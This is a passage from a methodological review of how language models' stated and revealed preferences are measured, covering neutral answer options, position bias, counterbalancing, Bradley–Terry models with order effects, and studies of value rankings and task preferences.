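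In the rest of the study, Khan and colleagues gave five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large) 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, all with four-point scales and answers from people in 15 countries. One question asks how important religion is in your life. They reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "Not at all important" instead of "Very important", and they compared replies that gave only the number with replies that gave the option's text.

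Both changes moved the answers of all five models significantly. The shifts were often larger than the standard deviation of average answers across countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. People within a country differ far more than national averages do, so a shift of 0.114 is small compared with the differences between individuals. It still matters for studies that match a model to the nearest country, because reversing the scale could have changed the match.

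Khan and colleagues also tested preferences that the models did not state directly. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs so that each pair expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The five models then rated 600 of these pairs. Switching between four, five and six answer points had a statistically significant but small effect for most of the cultural dimensions (0.031 to 0.088, on a scale from 0 to 1). Asking for two or three sentences of reasoning had effects of up to 0.770, though the two figures come from different formulas and can be compared only roughly. Most ratings were near neutral when the models rated each letter separately, and they spread more widely when the models compared two letters side by side.

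Telling the models to answer as a typical person from a given country did not make their answers resemble those of real people. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the countries' answers as those were from each other. The researchers' automatically optimised prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94.

### Sixteen values in the abstract and in dilemmas

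In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) offered neutral answers to 24 models. They tested whether the values a model endorses in general (its stated preferences) match the values behind its choices in specific situations (its revealed preferences). They used Chiu and colleagues' framework of 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, which are drawn from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published.

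For stated preferences, the prompt asks which of two values should generally take priority when they conflict. The neutral answers are that the two deserve equal weight, or that it depends or the model cannot decide. Each model answers 1,200 questions, which cover every pair of values in both orders and five wordings.

To measure revealed preferences, the researchers give the model 3,000 dilemmas, such as one in which it is an AI system monitoring a clinical trial, and the model picks one of two actions in each. Beforehand, a language model listed the values that support each action. Each choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for the values behind the other, and the researchers convert these results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

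This gives two rankings of the 16 values. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well they agree, from 1 (same order) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite order). The table shows the three set-ups that Mahajan and colleagues compared.

| Stated preferences | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | Two options | Varies widely, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Two options | Clearly higher overall, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
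| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

When stating preferences, the models gave neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. In the dilemmas, the Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models mostly still chose an action, while two 8-billion-parameter Mistral models gave a neutral answer to nearly every dilemma.

### What happens when the neutral answers drop out

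Mahajan and colleagues discard every "equal" and "depends" answer before they rank the values, because too many ties would leave no usable order. Discarding them can make the rankings more accurate or ruin them, depending on how many answers remain.

Each value appears in 150 of the 1,200 stated questions. Suppose a model has a clear preference in 60 of each value's questions, and truthfulness wins 45 of its 60 while privacy wins 30. The other 90 are near ties. If the model has to choose, small differences in wording could give a value anywhere from 35 to 55 wins in those 90 questions. Truthfulness would then have a win rate between 53% and 67%, and privacy between 43% and 57%, so privacy could come out ahead. With a neutral option, the near ties no longer count, and the rates are 75% and 50%. The ranking then depends only on clear preferences, which are also more likely to show up in the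 dilemmas.

If 95% of a model's answers are neutral, only seven or eight of the 150 answers for each value are not, so the ranking is mostly luck. Correlations between random rankings of 16 items average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.26. A correlation of −0.3 in the third set-up therefore doesn't mean that a model acts against its stated values. Mahajan and colleagues exclude models with more than 99% neutral answers from the comparison, but the dilemma ranking of a model with 98% would still be based on only about 60 of the 3,000 dilemmas.

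The remaining answers are also not a random sample. A value with decisive answers only against weak rivals can win every one of those comparisons and rank above a value that won 70% of its comparisons against strong rivals. In the dilemmas, a cautious model may choose an action only when the other is plainly wrong, and the values in those cases may differ from the values that guide its choices elsewhere.

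In the second set-up, more capable models agreed more closely with themselves. The rank correlation between capability and agreement was 0.58 among the 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The other two set-ups showed no clear relationship, so a researcher who used only two-option questions would have concluded that more capable models are no more consistent.

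The neutral answers need not drop out at all. A common statistical model of paired choices, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each option a strength s and makes x beat y with probability s(x) / (s(x) + s(y)). One extension adds a probability for ties:

P(tie) = ν√(s(x)s(y)) / (s(x) + s(y) + ν√(s(x)s(y))),

where ν measures how readily the model calls a tie. If ν is 2, two equally strong options tie half the time, and two options whose strengths differ by a factor of 100 tie 17% of the time. Fitting this to a model's answers would show whether its neutral answers cluster on pairs of similar strength, as indifference predicts, or are spread over all the pairs.

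Mahajan and colleagues also told each model to follow its own stated ranking, then repeated the dilemmas. Agreement improved slightly for a few models and fell for many, including all the Claude models. This is some evidence that the ranking doesn't describe priorities the models can apply, though applying an ordered list of 16 values to every dilemma is hard in itself.

### What "no preference" could mean

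GPT-4o may be indifferent to nationality. If so, its ranking on the four-point scale came from noise or from associations that have little to do with the worth of a life, and a different wording should change the ranking.

GPT-4o may also be applying a norm. Developers train chat models to treat people equally, and a question about saving a person from one country or another has a clear approved answer. This would explain why GPT-4o never deviated in 330 tries. Following a norm can still be equal treatment, as when a doctor treats patients equally because the hospital requires it. But the norm would be hiding a preference if GPT-4o favoured some nationalities whenever a task didn't make the comparison obvious.

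A neutral answer can also mean that the question leaves out something important. For example, nobody can sensibly rank privacy above or below security for every situation. The dilemmas supply some of the missing detail, so a model that answers "it depends" to the abstract question should choose more often in the dilemmas. The Llama models did choose an action in most dilemmas, but the two Mistral models still declined to choose in nearly all of them, so missing detail explains at most part of the Mistral models' neutral answers.

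"Equal" and "it depends" can also describe different states. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), a theoretical paper about learning people's values from their choices, separates indifference from conflict, in which a person's values pull in opposite directions. Both can produce an even split in a forced choice. If one of two jobs then adds a small bonus, someone who was indifferent between them will take it, while someone who was torn may still be undecided.

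Finally, the model may favor middle answers, and "No preference" was the middle answer on Khan and colleagues' scale. Their cover letter test makes this less likely, because the models' ratings were widely spread on almost the same five-point scale, with "No preference" at 3. However, the published results combine five models, and GPT-4o could differ from the rest.

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) also provides evidence against a general tendency for models to opt out when they can. It tested four models on selection problems that included "none of the above" as an answer. No model chose that answer when the problem had a solution. When there was no solution, GPT-5.2 chose it 61% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 3%. However, unlike value questions, these problems have right answers.

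Khan and colleagues always listed "no preference" as number 3, and Mahajan and colleagues always listed "equal" as C and "depends" as D. A model that tends to pick D regardless of the question would therefore appear to think that the answer depends on context. Swapping the two substantive options doesn't detect this, because the neutral answers stay where they are.

### Leanings that neutrality may hide

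Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, defend leaving out a neutral option by arguing, as others have about political tests, that trained caution hides a model's leanings. They cite a 2025 study by Bai and colleagues in which models that avoided open bias still showed biased associations. Jee and Shaw asked eight models which of two films they preferred, randomised the order, and accepted only "A" or "B". GPT-5.4 chose critically acclaimed films with modest box office over hits without critical recognition 87.8% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 77.7% of the time. A model trained to disclaim personal tastes might well have answered "no preference" to every pair, which would have hidden this pattern.

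The rankings were stable when Jee and Shaw repeated the experiment, so forced choices can measure something real. It is less clear what they measure, because the rankings changed when the prompt asked the models what they would recommend to a general audience instead of what they preferred. Jee and Shaw take no position on whether the models have taste.

In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' leanings survive a neutral option. Their questions lack the information needed for a correct answer, such as whether a school should hire Mary or James as a math teacher. They ran each question in both orders, 25 times per prompt, and then added a third answer, "Prefer not to answer". They measured skew as the gap between the two sides' shares of choices, from 0 (an even split) to 100 (always the same side). With the neutral option, they calculated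 this gap only from replies that picked a side. The table shows their results on gender for two of the ten main models.

| Question | Llama 3.1 70B, neutral answers | Llama 3.1 70B, skew without and with the option | Qwen3.5 27B, neutral answers | Qwen3.5 27B, skew without and with the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped against counter-stereotyped sentence (StereoSet) | 2.2% | 61.0, 60.8 | 10.8% | 58.0, 63.8 |
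| The same, with sentences from Reddit (RedditBias) | 19.9% | 74.6, 80.4 | 22.1% | 71.2, 82.2 |
| Which person an ambiguous story is about (BBQ) | 92.6% | 26.0, 14.4 | 98.6% | 10.4, 3.0 |
| Which group gets an advantage (DiscrimEvalGen) | 91.9% | 77.4, 32.6 | 98.0% | 10.4, 4.0 |
| Who is likelier to have written a toxic sentence (DecodingTrust) | 24.4% | 95.2, 96.6 | 84.0% | 44.8, 63.2 |

Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that the neutral option has only a marginal effect on the models' preferences. That fits the two sentence benchmarks, where the models rarely took it, so most of the original choices remained. It doesn't fit BBQ, where the models declined at least 80% of the time and the skew fell by five points or more in nine of the ten.

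The toxic sentences are better evidence for hidden leanings. Qwen3.5 27B declined to choose 84% of the time, but it picked the same gender in about 82% of the remaining replies. Some of that skew comes from selection, because a model is most likely to choose where its lean is strongest, just as discarding ties in *Mind the Gap* left the clearest preferences. Across all replies, the gap between the two genders shrank from 44.8 points to about 10, so the neutral option greatly reduced how often Qwen expressed the lean but did not remove the lean itself.

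The models also sometimes claimed to pick at random. Marcuzzi and colleagues searched for such claims and checked whether the model picked the same side after they swapped the options, which a fair random choice would do half the time. Most models did so more often. On StereoSet sentences, the rate ranged from 58.6% to 81.8%. A model's claim that it has no reason to choose is therefore weak evidence that its choices are even. When the prompt told models to answer randomly, most stayed skewed, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.6 35B came much closer to an even split.

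Mazeika reported that exchange rates came closer to equality when models could reason first. But in Marcuzzi and colleagues' comparisons, step-by-step reasoning usually made the skew larger and more consistent across 54 versions of the prompt. Questions about one person at a time, such as whether the school should hire Mary, mostly showed little bias with or without reasoning.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

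The table sets out what each explanation of a neutral answer predicts if researchers change the question.

| Explanation | Neutral answer moved elsewhere in the list | One option clearly improved | Missing details supplied | Forced choice in new wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Still chosen | Takes the better option | Still neutral | No steady ranking |
| Norm of equal treatment | Still chosen | Takes the better option | Still neutral | May show a steady ranking |
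| Dependence on context | Still chosen | May stay neutral | Makes a choice | Ranking changes with the situation |
| Midpoint habit | Keeps choosing the middle | Keeps choosing the middle | Keeps choosing the middle | May show a steady ranking |

The most useful experiment on how GPT-4o values lives of different nationalities would vary the number of lives, as Mazeika and colleagues did, but also offer "No preference". If GPT-4o values lives equally, or follows a norm that it should, it will choose "No preference" between one American and one Japanese person, and it will choose ten Americans over one Japanese person. If the fitted utilities are right, it will choose one Japanese person over one American, and "No preference" between ten Americans and one Japanese person. The number of lives at which it chooses "No preference" would measure the exchange rate directly, without a fitted curve.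 Khan and colleagues have already tested one life against one with a neutral option, and their result favours equal value or a norm.

Telling whether a model that answers neutrally is indifferent or following a norm requires evidence from outside the questionnaire. A ranking of nationalities that appears only in forced choices, and disappears when the model ranks patients or allocates aid without being asked to compare nationalities, would matter little in practice. Zhou and Ackerman looked for an effect of forced-choice rankings on the quality of models' writing and found none. The outcomes they contrasted differed by 2.18 on average on the fitted scale, so they were not nearly equal.

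Researchers can also check whether a model uses a neutral option correctly when the right answer is known. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) does this with a prompt describing a user who, for instance, prefers stable outcomes but is indifferent between vivid and muted colours. The model then answers the same kind of item in three ways: it reports what the description states, makes a forced choice for the user, or chooses from a list that includes "indifferent". If a model can't identify someone else's stated indifference, there is little reason to trust its own "no preference" answers.

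### Letting a model turn a task down

Anthropic ran a related test with tasks instead of outcomes, described in the system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), the report on the model's testing published at release. Anthropic gave the model pairs of tasks and told it to complete whichever it preferred. The tasks varied in difficulty, topic, type and likely impact on the world. Some let the model opt out, such as "Do nothing" or "Discontinue this interaction", and others gave it a free choice, such as "Do anything you like". Anthropic ran 75 rounds of comparisons and computed Elo ratings.

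An Elo rating shows only how a task compares with other tasks, so the lowest-rated task could be one the model dislikes or one it likes slightly less than the rest. Anthropic used the average rating of the opt-out tasks as a zero point. Of the harmful tasks, 87.2% fell below it, so Claude would generally rather do nothing than work on them. Only 7.9% of tasks with a positive impact fell below it. Claude also preferred free-choice tasks to prescribed ones and leaned weakly towards easier tasks.

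Unlike a neutral option, an opt-out task doesn't let Claude answer that it has no preference between two ordinary tasks, so it still has to pick one. The zero point also depends on training. Developers train models to be helpful, so "Do nothing" probably rates low, and many tasks will rank above it even if the model has little preference for them. Training models to refuse harmful requests would also produce the aversion to harmful tasks. Anthropic writes that it is not confident the results reveal anything meaningful about Claude's welfare or moral status.

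In another test in the same card, Anthropic simulated 850 users and let Claude end each conversation at any time. Claude most often did so with users who asked for harmful content, privacy violations or sexual material, and least often with users who wanted help with code, legal questions or explanations of concepts. These results agree with the task ratings, and since the test had no lettered or ordered options, the aversion to harmful work can't be an artefact of the forced-choice format. Anthropic has since cited the preference tests when explaining why it lets Claude end some conversations.

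Later system cards still report task preferences. According to *Task Preferences*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic compared 3,600 synthetic tasks in pairs, and Mythos Preview's preferences correlated more strongly with difficulty than those of any other model in the test. Anthropic reports in the card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) that the model was somewhat more likely than its predecessors to choose greater helpfulness to the user over its own circumstances. Its answers also repeatedly included requests for the testers to check its self-reports against evidence from its internal states.

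*Do LLMs have stable preferences*, a small independent follow-up to the Claude Opus 4 test, compared choices with and without the option to decline. It gave GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 ten of Anthropic's published tasks plus "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". In one version the models replied in free text and could decline both tasks, while in the other the software forced them to name one. With "Do nothing" set to zero, each task was on the same side of zero in both formats and both models, but the sizes of the ratings differed substantially.

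When they could answer in free text, both models often refused to choose between two tasks they disliked. When Haiku was asked to choose between writing a denial of the Holocaust and planning to spread extremism through schools, it declined and wrote, "I don't have hidden preferences between bad options." The forced format still produced ratings for both tasks. This helped the researcher estimate how strongly the models disliked each one, but for a pair like this, the order may exist only because the software required an answer.

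## What an even split means after the options are swapped

After counterbalancing, a model that always picks the same position chooses each option 50% of the time, just as an indifferent model does. Won and colleagues measured how often this happens and under what conditions.

### Forty answers to each dilemma

Each of the 18 dilemmas sets two values against each other, such as consistency against mercy, candour against care, or tradition against innovation. The prompts were in Korean and asked for a single letter. Nine models answered each dilemma 40 times, with each option labelled "A" in 20 of the replies.

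For each dilemma, Won and colleagues took the share P of replies that chose one particular option. They computed 2 × |P − 0.5| and averaged it over the 18 dilemmas. This index is 1 for a model that always picks the same option within each dilemma and 0 for a model that splits evenly on all of them.

The index depends only on how much the model's share of "A" answers changes when the options are swapped. Suppose a model answers "A" in a share p of replies when x is option A, and in a share q when x is option B. It then chooses x in a share p of replies in the first order and 1 − q in the second. Averaging these shares gives P = (p + 1 − q) / 2, and the index for that dilemma is |p − q|.

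| Behaviour | Answers "A" when x is A | Answers "A" when x is B | Chooses x overall | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly prefers x | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Mildly prefers x | 73% | 27% | 73% | 0.46 |
| Indifferent, picks a letter at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always answers "B" | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0 |

With 20 replies per order, a model that picks letters at random would score about 0.13, because the two counts differ by luck, while a model that always answers "B" would score 0. A very low index therefore suggests that the model keeps picking the same letter. In a side test on eight questions of taste, such as choosing a café name or a pair of colours, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.03. Won and colleagues write that they can't distinguish this result from indifference. If they again collected 40 replies per question, it is more likely that the model kept picking the same letter.

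### The softest models were the most locked

To detect position lock, the researchers checked whether the model's majority letter was the same in both orders.

| Model | Index | Dilemmas with the same majority letter in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 1 of 18 |
| Grok-3 | 0.79 | 2 of 18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.79 | 3 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 4 of 18 |
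| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 1 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 of 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 | 18 of 18 |

The three models that look least committed also have the most position lock. DeepSeek answered "B" in 95% of its replies. Opus scored only 0.17 on its 11 locked dilemmas but 0.62 on the other seven, and Sonnet scored 0.09 on its locked dilemmas and 0.87 on the others. Sonnet's overall score of 0.48 reflects a firm side on half of the dilemmas and almost no preference on the rest, not mild commitment throughout.

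An earlier version of the paper treated the index as measuring a trait of each model, how sharply it commits to a choice. It set aside only DeepSeek as not engaging with the dilemmas. The current version calls that reading of low scores a mistake.

Across the nine models, the index and the share of locked dilemmas have a correlation of −0.986. Most of this follows from the arithmetic above. On a locked dilemma, p and q are both above one half or both below it, so with 20 replies per order they can differ by at most 0.45 (for example, 20 "A" replies in one order and 11 in the other). On other dilemmas they can differ by up to 1, so locked dilemmas pull the average down. Won and colleagues found a correlation of −0.966 without DeepSeek and −0.991 without the four Anthropic models. They take this stability to mean that the correlation comes from how the index works and not from these particular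 models.

### How much lock chance can produce

A model with no letter bias can look locked to one letter by chance. If it picks "A" or "B" at random, 20 replies in one order give a majority for "A" 41.2% of the time, a majority for "B" equally often, and a tie 17.6% of the time. The chance of the same majority in both orders is 2 × 0.412² = 33.9%, so about 6 of 18 dilemmas would look locked. Won and colleagues compare their counts with this figure. DeepSeek's 18 and Opus's 11 are clearly above it, but Won and colleagues call Sonnet's 9 undetermined because a model choosing at random could plausibly reach 9.

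That comparison is probably too cautious for Sonnet, because it assumes a model that is indifferent on all 18 dilemmas, and Sonnet was not. Its index of 0.87 on the nine dilemmas where it was not locked means that at most about one of them was an even split. Sonnet could therefore have been indifferent on at most about ten dilemmas. By chance, it would have looked locked on three or four of those ten, and on nine of them less than once in a thousand tries.

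The majority test also does not measure how lopsided the letter counts are. A model that picks at random would give the same letter in at least 30 of its 40 replies on only about one dilemma in 450, so an exact count of letters would distinguish random answers from a strong pull toward one letter much better. Won and colleagues suggest such a test but have not run it. Even an exact test would not show whether a locked model had a preference between the options that was hidden by its pull toward one letter.

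The software that reads the replies can also make a dilemma appear locked. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer in the requested format in 26 of 40 replies, with sentences such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B." The researchers' first program accepted any "A" or "B" anywhere in the text, so it took a letter from these refusals and classified the dilemma as locked. When they counted only replies that began with "A" or "B", that dilemma was no longer locked, but a different one was.

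### The access route and reasoning

The strongest evidence that a low index can hide a preference comes from asking the same model the same questions in different ways. Won and colleagues first used the software customers commonly use to reach each model. They then sent the questions directly to the developer's programming interface, and finally allowed the models to reason before answering. The table repeats the shares of locked dilemmas given earlier for DeepSeek and Opus, adds the index in brackets, and includes two more models.

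| Model | Usual client | Direct interface | Reasoning allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.00 (0.06) | no figure | 0.22 (0.63) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.61 (0.34) | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.22 (0.64) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.50 (0.48) | 0.28 (0.79) | 0.17 (0.67) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.06 (0.77) | 0.11 (0.85) | 0.06 (0.76) |

DeepSeek's answers seemed perfectly neutral through the client but clearly favored one side on most dilemmas once the model could reason. Opus's index nearly doubled when the model moved to the direct interface, then stayed level while its lock kept falling. So the index and the lock don't always move together within a model, although they do across the nine models in their usual clients.

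The client changed which side a model took as well as how firmly. Between Anthropic's command-line client and the direct interface, the share of replies in which Opus chose a given option shifted by 0.31 on average, and its majority choice reversed on four dilemmas. Sonnet's share shifted by 0.17 with no reversals, which fits a model that is no longer locked to one answer slot and so shows its preference. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed between their usual client and the direct interface (0.008 and 0.051). Through a third client, GPT-5.5's answers shifted by about 0.25, and three dilemmas reversed.

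To find out what in a client could have this effect, Won and colleagues tested Opus and Sonnet through the direct interface with and without a system prompt (instructions that software places before the user's message), changing nothing else. The prompt, written in the style of instructions for an AI agent, shifted Opus's choices by 0.170 and Sonnet's by 0.126. Without it, Opus declined to answer 85 of 720 times, often because a single letter would distort a judgment that depended on the situation. With it, Opus never declined. A system prompt can therefore change both a model's choices and whether it accepts the format. But Opus's answers with the prompt were slightly further from those it gave through Anthropic's own client (0.336) than its answers without the prompt were (0.309), so the cause of the client's effect remains unknown.

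The explanation that reasoning releases the lock is also less certain than it appears from the table. Even with reasoning allowed at maximum effort, Opus used it in only 127 of 720 replies, and never on nine of the 18 dilemmas. It reasoned more often when the dilemmas were in English, in 562 of 720 replies. On the direct interface, its index was 0.82 in English and 0.66 in Korean.

A later model, Claude Opus 5, took firm sides in English even without reasoning. As Won and colleagues raised its reasoning setting in five steps, the share of replies in which it reasoned rose from 0% to 21.8%. The index stayed between 0.925 and 0.961, and at most one dilemma was locked at any step. In a separate Korean test, Opus 5 reasoned in 68.3% of replies but had three locked dilemmas and an index of 0.83. More reasoning therefore doesn't always go with less lock, at least when the language changes too.

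The Korean test covered four Anthropic models under the same settings. Opus 5 had three locked dilemmas, while Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 each had four. Their indexes ran from 0.67 to 0.83, too high for many of the dilemmas to have been even splits. Chance could explain about 7 of the 15 locked cases, by the rough allowance used for Sonnet above. So newer models probably still lock on some dilemmas even when they can reason, but a difference of one dilemma in 18 is too small to show which model locks less.

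Won and colleagues argue only that a locked answer is invalid, because it reflects the option's letter, while an answer that follows the content is valid for the conditions under which the model gave it. They don't treat the answers given with reasoning as a model's true values. They also list several limits. They wrote the 18 dilemmas themselves and did not validate them as a psychological scale. With 40 replies, the standard error of a share near one half is about 0.08, so small departures from an even split can't be trusted. Four of the nine models come from one company, and a client update could change any of the figures.

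### Averaging shrinks real preferences

As shown earlier, averaging the shares from the two orders pulls a preference towards an even split, and a strong tilt can almost erase the preference from the average. Suppose the content preference u for x is 1 and the tilt b towards "A" is 4. The model chooses x 99.3% of the time when x is option A and 4.7% of the time when x is option B. The average is 52%, compared with 73% without the tilt. A researcher would need about 250 replies for 52% to be two standard errors above an even split. With only 40 replies, there is about a one in three chance that the model would answer "A" every time.

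The table shows how the averaged share changes with the size of the tilt.

| Content preference | No tilt | b = 2 | b = 4 | b = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 1 | 73% | 61% | 52% | 50% |
| u = 3 | 95% | 86% | 63% | 52% |
| u = 5 | 99% | 98% | 87% | 63% |

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, a method for correcting language models that judge other models' replies, give the exact size of this effect. If t = tanh(b/2) and v = tanh(u/2), where tanh is a function that runs from −1 to 1, then

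averaged share − ½ = (share without tilt − ½) × (1 − t²) / (1 − v²t²).

For small preferences the last factor is close to 1 − t², which is 0.79 when b = 1, 0.42 when b = 2 and 0.07 when b = 4. The factor is never negative, so the favourite in each pair stays the favourite, as in the earlier arithmetic on GPT-4o's utilities. If a model's tilt is constant, a stronger preference still gives a higher average within that model.

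Comparisons between models don't have that protection. A model with u = 3 and b = 6 averages 52%, while one with u = 1 and b = 2 averages 61%, so the model with the stronger preference appears to have the weaker one. An index like the one above would rank the two in the wrong order, even though neither model is completely locked.

Estimates of the tilt vary widely. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, had models compare answers to factual questions and estimated each model's tilt towards the answer shown first or second. On the scale of b, the tilt was 0.35 towards the first answer for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.08 towards the first for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, and 1.30 towards the second for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Averaging the two orders would shrink small preferences by about 3%, 24% and 33% respectively. With the tilt estimated earlier for GPT-4o-mini, between about 4.7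 and 6.1, averaging would remove nearly all of a small preference.

This matters even in tests with a right answer. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models read two stories and pick the one whose author had been given a secret word. When the stories appeared in only one order, DeepSeek chose "Story 1" 76% of the time and Claude Sonnet 72%. The researchers therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results, which removes the advantage from lucky placement but also lowers the scores of models that can detect the secret. For example, a model that would be right 73% of the time without a tilt would average 68% with a tilt of about 1.15, which would make a model with no other preference choose "Story 1" 76% of the time.

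Averaging also makes consistent preferences look inconsistent in size. Suppose that in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds, the scale on which u and b add up) a model prefers x to y by 2, y to z by 2, and therefore x to z by 4, and has a tilt of 4. The averaged shares are 56%, 56% and 75%, which convert back to log-odds of 0.23, 0.23 and 1.10. On a single scale of worth, the two small steps should add up to the large one, but they add up to 0.46, less than half of 1.10. Cai and colleagues prove that, for almost any set of scores, averaged answers to three such pairs can't fit one scale exactly, though they add that the error can be small when the tilt is modest or the items are close in worth. A random utility model fitted to pooled answers treats the mismatch as noise.

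### Recovering the preference

If a researcher can see the probabilities of the letters, averaging log-odds instead of shares recovers the preference. With u = 1 and b = 4, the log-odds of choosing x are 5 in one order and −3 in the other, and their average is u = 1.

Averaging the log-odds from the two orders often fails with sampled replies. In the first order, the model usually chooses x in all 20 replies, which gives infinite log-odds. In the second, it chooses x in about one reply out of 20. A common fix is to add half a reply to the count for each option. If the model chooses x 20 times in the first order and once in the second, the corrected estimate is 64%. If it happens to choose x zero times in the second order, the estimate falls to 50%, so a single reply out of 40 determines whether the model appears to have a preference.

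A better use of limited data is to include the order effect in the statistical model. Davidson and Beaver proposed this in 1977 as an extension of the Bradley–Terry model, in which each item has a strength s. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe the same formula for taste tests, where people may prefer whatever they try first, and for sport, where teams win more often at home. If x comes first,

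P(x beats y) = γ s(x) / (γ s(x) + s(y)),

where γ is the advantage of coming first. Its logarithm is b, and the logarithm of s(x)/s(y) is u, so this is the earlier formula in another form. The extended model estimates γ and all the strengths together from every comparison.

The gain comes from items that appear in many pairs. Suppose x and y are the options in the example above, where the tilt hides a preference of 1, and z is much worse than both, by 5 against x and 4 against y. When z is option A, the tilt favours z, so the model chooses x over z 73% of the time and y over z 50% of the time. These results show the gap between x and y, even though comparing the two directly gives a near tie. A fitted model uses this information, but averaging the wins within each pair doesn't. This doesn't help with Won and colleagues' dilemmas, because no option appears in more than one of them.

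### When the data can separate order from preference

Cai and colleagues work out which sets of comparisons allow a researcher to estimate the order effect. Showing just one pair in both orders is enough if a chain of comparisons links all the items. Showing every pair in a single order can also be enough. If x comes before y, y before z, and x before z, the three log-odds are u(x, y) + b, u(y, z) + b and u(x, z) + b. Adding the first two and subtracting the third cancels the preferences and leaves b.

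A study cannot estimate a model's tilt towards a label separately from its preferences if items of one kind are always listed before items of another. Suppose a study compares lives with sums of money and always lists the life as option A. A model with a tilt of 2 towards "A" then gives exactly the same answers as a model with no tilt that values every life 2 units more, so collecting more replies cannot tell them apart.

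The method also fails on a completely locked model. If every reply is "B", the best fit makes the order effect infinitely large, and any ranking of the items fits equally well. Butler and Whelan give procedures for finding cases where estimates become infinite or the data leave a probability undetermined. DeepSeek is close to this case when used through its usual client, where 95% of its answers were "B".

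Cai and colleagues tested their version on more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 models that compared chatbot replies in both orders. Each model has its own order effect. To test unbalanced orders, they took the five most order-sensitive models they had chosen for this test and kept 95% of the pairs in one order. A method that pooled the verdicts without accounting for order became much worse at predicting human preferences, while the versions with an order term remained stable. The same happened when they added eight artificial judges that answered only by position. These verdicts were judgments of quality, which can be compared with human ratings, so the result doesn't show that the method would recover a model's values.

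The order term also assumes that the tilt is the same for every pair, which may be wrong. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) makes this point about chess, where stronger players may gain more from having the white pieces. For language models, Bhatt and Ivanova found that a correction estimated with one prompt rarely worked with another, and GPT-4o-mini's estimated tilt changed when a critic repeated the same question. Assuming a constant tilt is easier to defend when every question uses the same template than when a study mixes dilemmas with different wordings. Butler and Whelan describe a version that gives each item its own advantage from coming first, but it requires estimating many more quantities.

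Swapping the options doesn't remove a bias toward a feature of the option itself, such as its length, and neither does an order term. If a model prefers longer answers, the longer option benefits in both orders, and the bias becomes part of u. Xu and colleagues show that comparisons alone can't separate such a bias from real quality, because every item always has its own length. In 48 sets of real verdicts, their statistical model fitted the data exactly as well whatever size of length bias they assumed. Using 26 times as many comparisons didn't help. They could separate the two only by showing the same content in both a short and a long version. Won and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by giving the two options of each dilemma similar length and framing. But they didn't test rewritten versions of the options, so part of a model's apparent choice of mercy over consistency could still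 come from how each option was phrased.

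## Choices that hold when the options are swapped

When a model picks the same option in both orders, it probably chose based on the option's content. Several studies measure how often this happens, and the rate depends heavily on the model and the question.

### Models choosing between human and model-written text

In 2025, Laurito and colleagues reported that language models favour text written by language models, a tendency they called AI–AI bias. For each of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, they had one description by a person and one by each of five models. The same five models chose between the human description and a model-written one, with each pair shown in both orders. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, depending on which model was choosing, while people chose them 36% of the time.

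Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed these data to find out whether models prefer their own writing in particular. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the answer matters to its business. For 27 of the 75 combinations of writer, chooser and subject, the records include how often the chooser took the text listed first, which is enough to sort nearly all items into four patterns.

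| Choice when the model's text comes first | Choice when the human's text comes first | What decided the item |
|---|---|---|
| Model's text | Model's text | Content |
| Human's text | Human's text | Content |
| Model's text | Human's text | Position (first both times) |
| Human's text | Model's text | Position (second both times) |

The share of items decided by position ranged from 8% to 84% across the 27 runs, with a median of 40%. The classification of each item is approximate because the chooser usually saw it only once in each order. A model that chose at random would pick the same position in both orders for half the items, and those items would count as decided by position.

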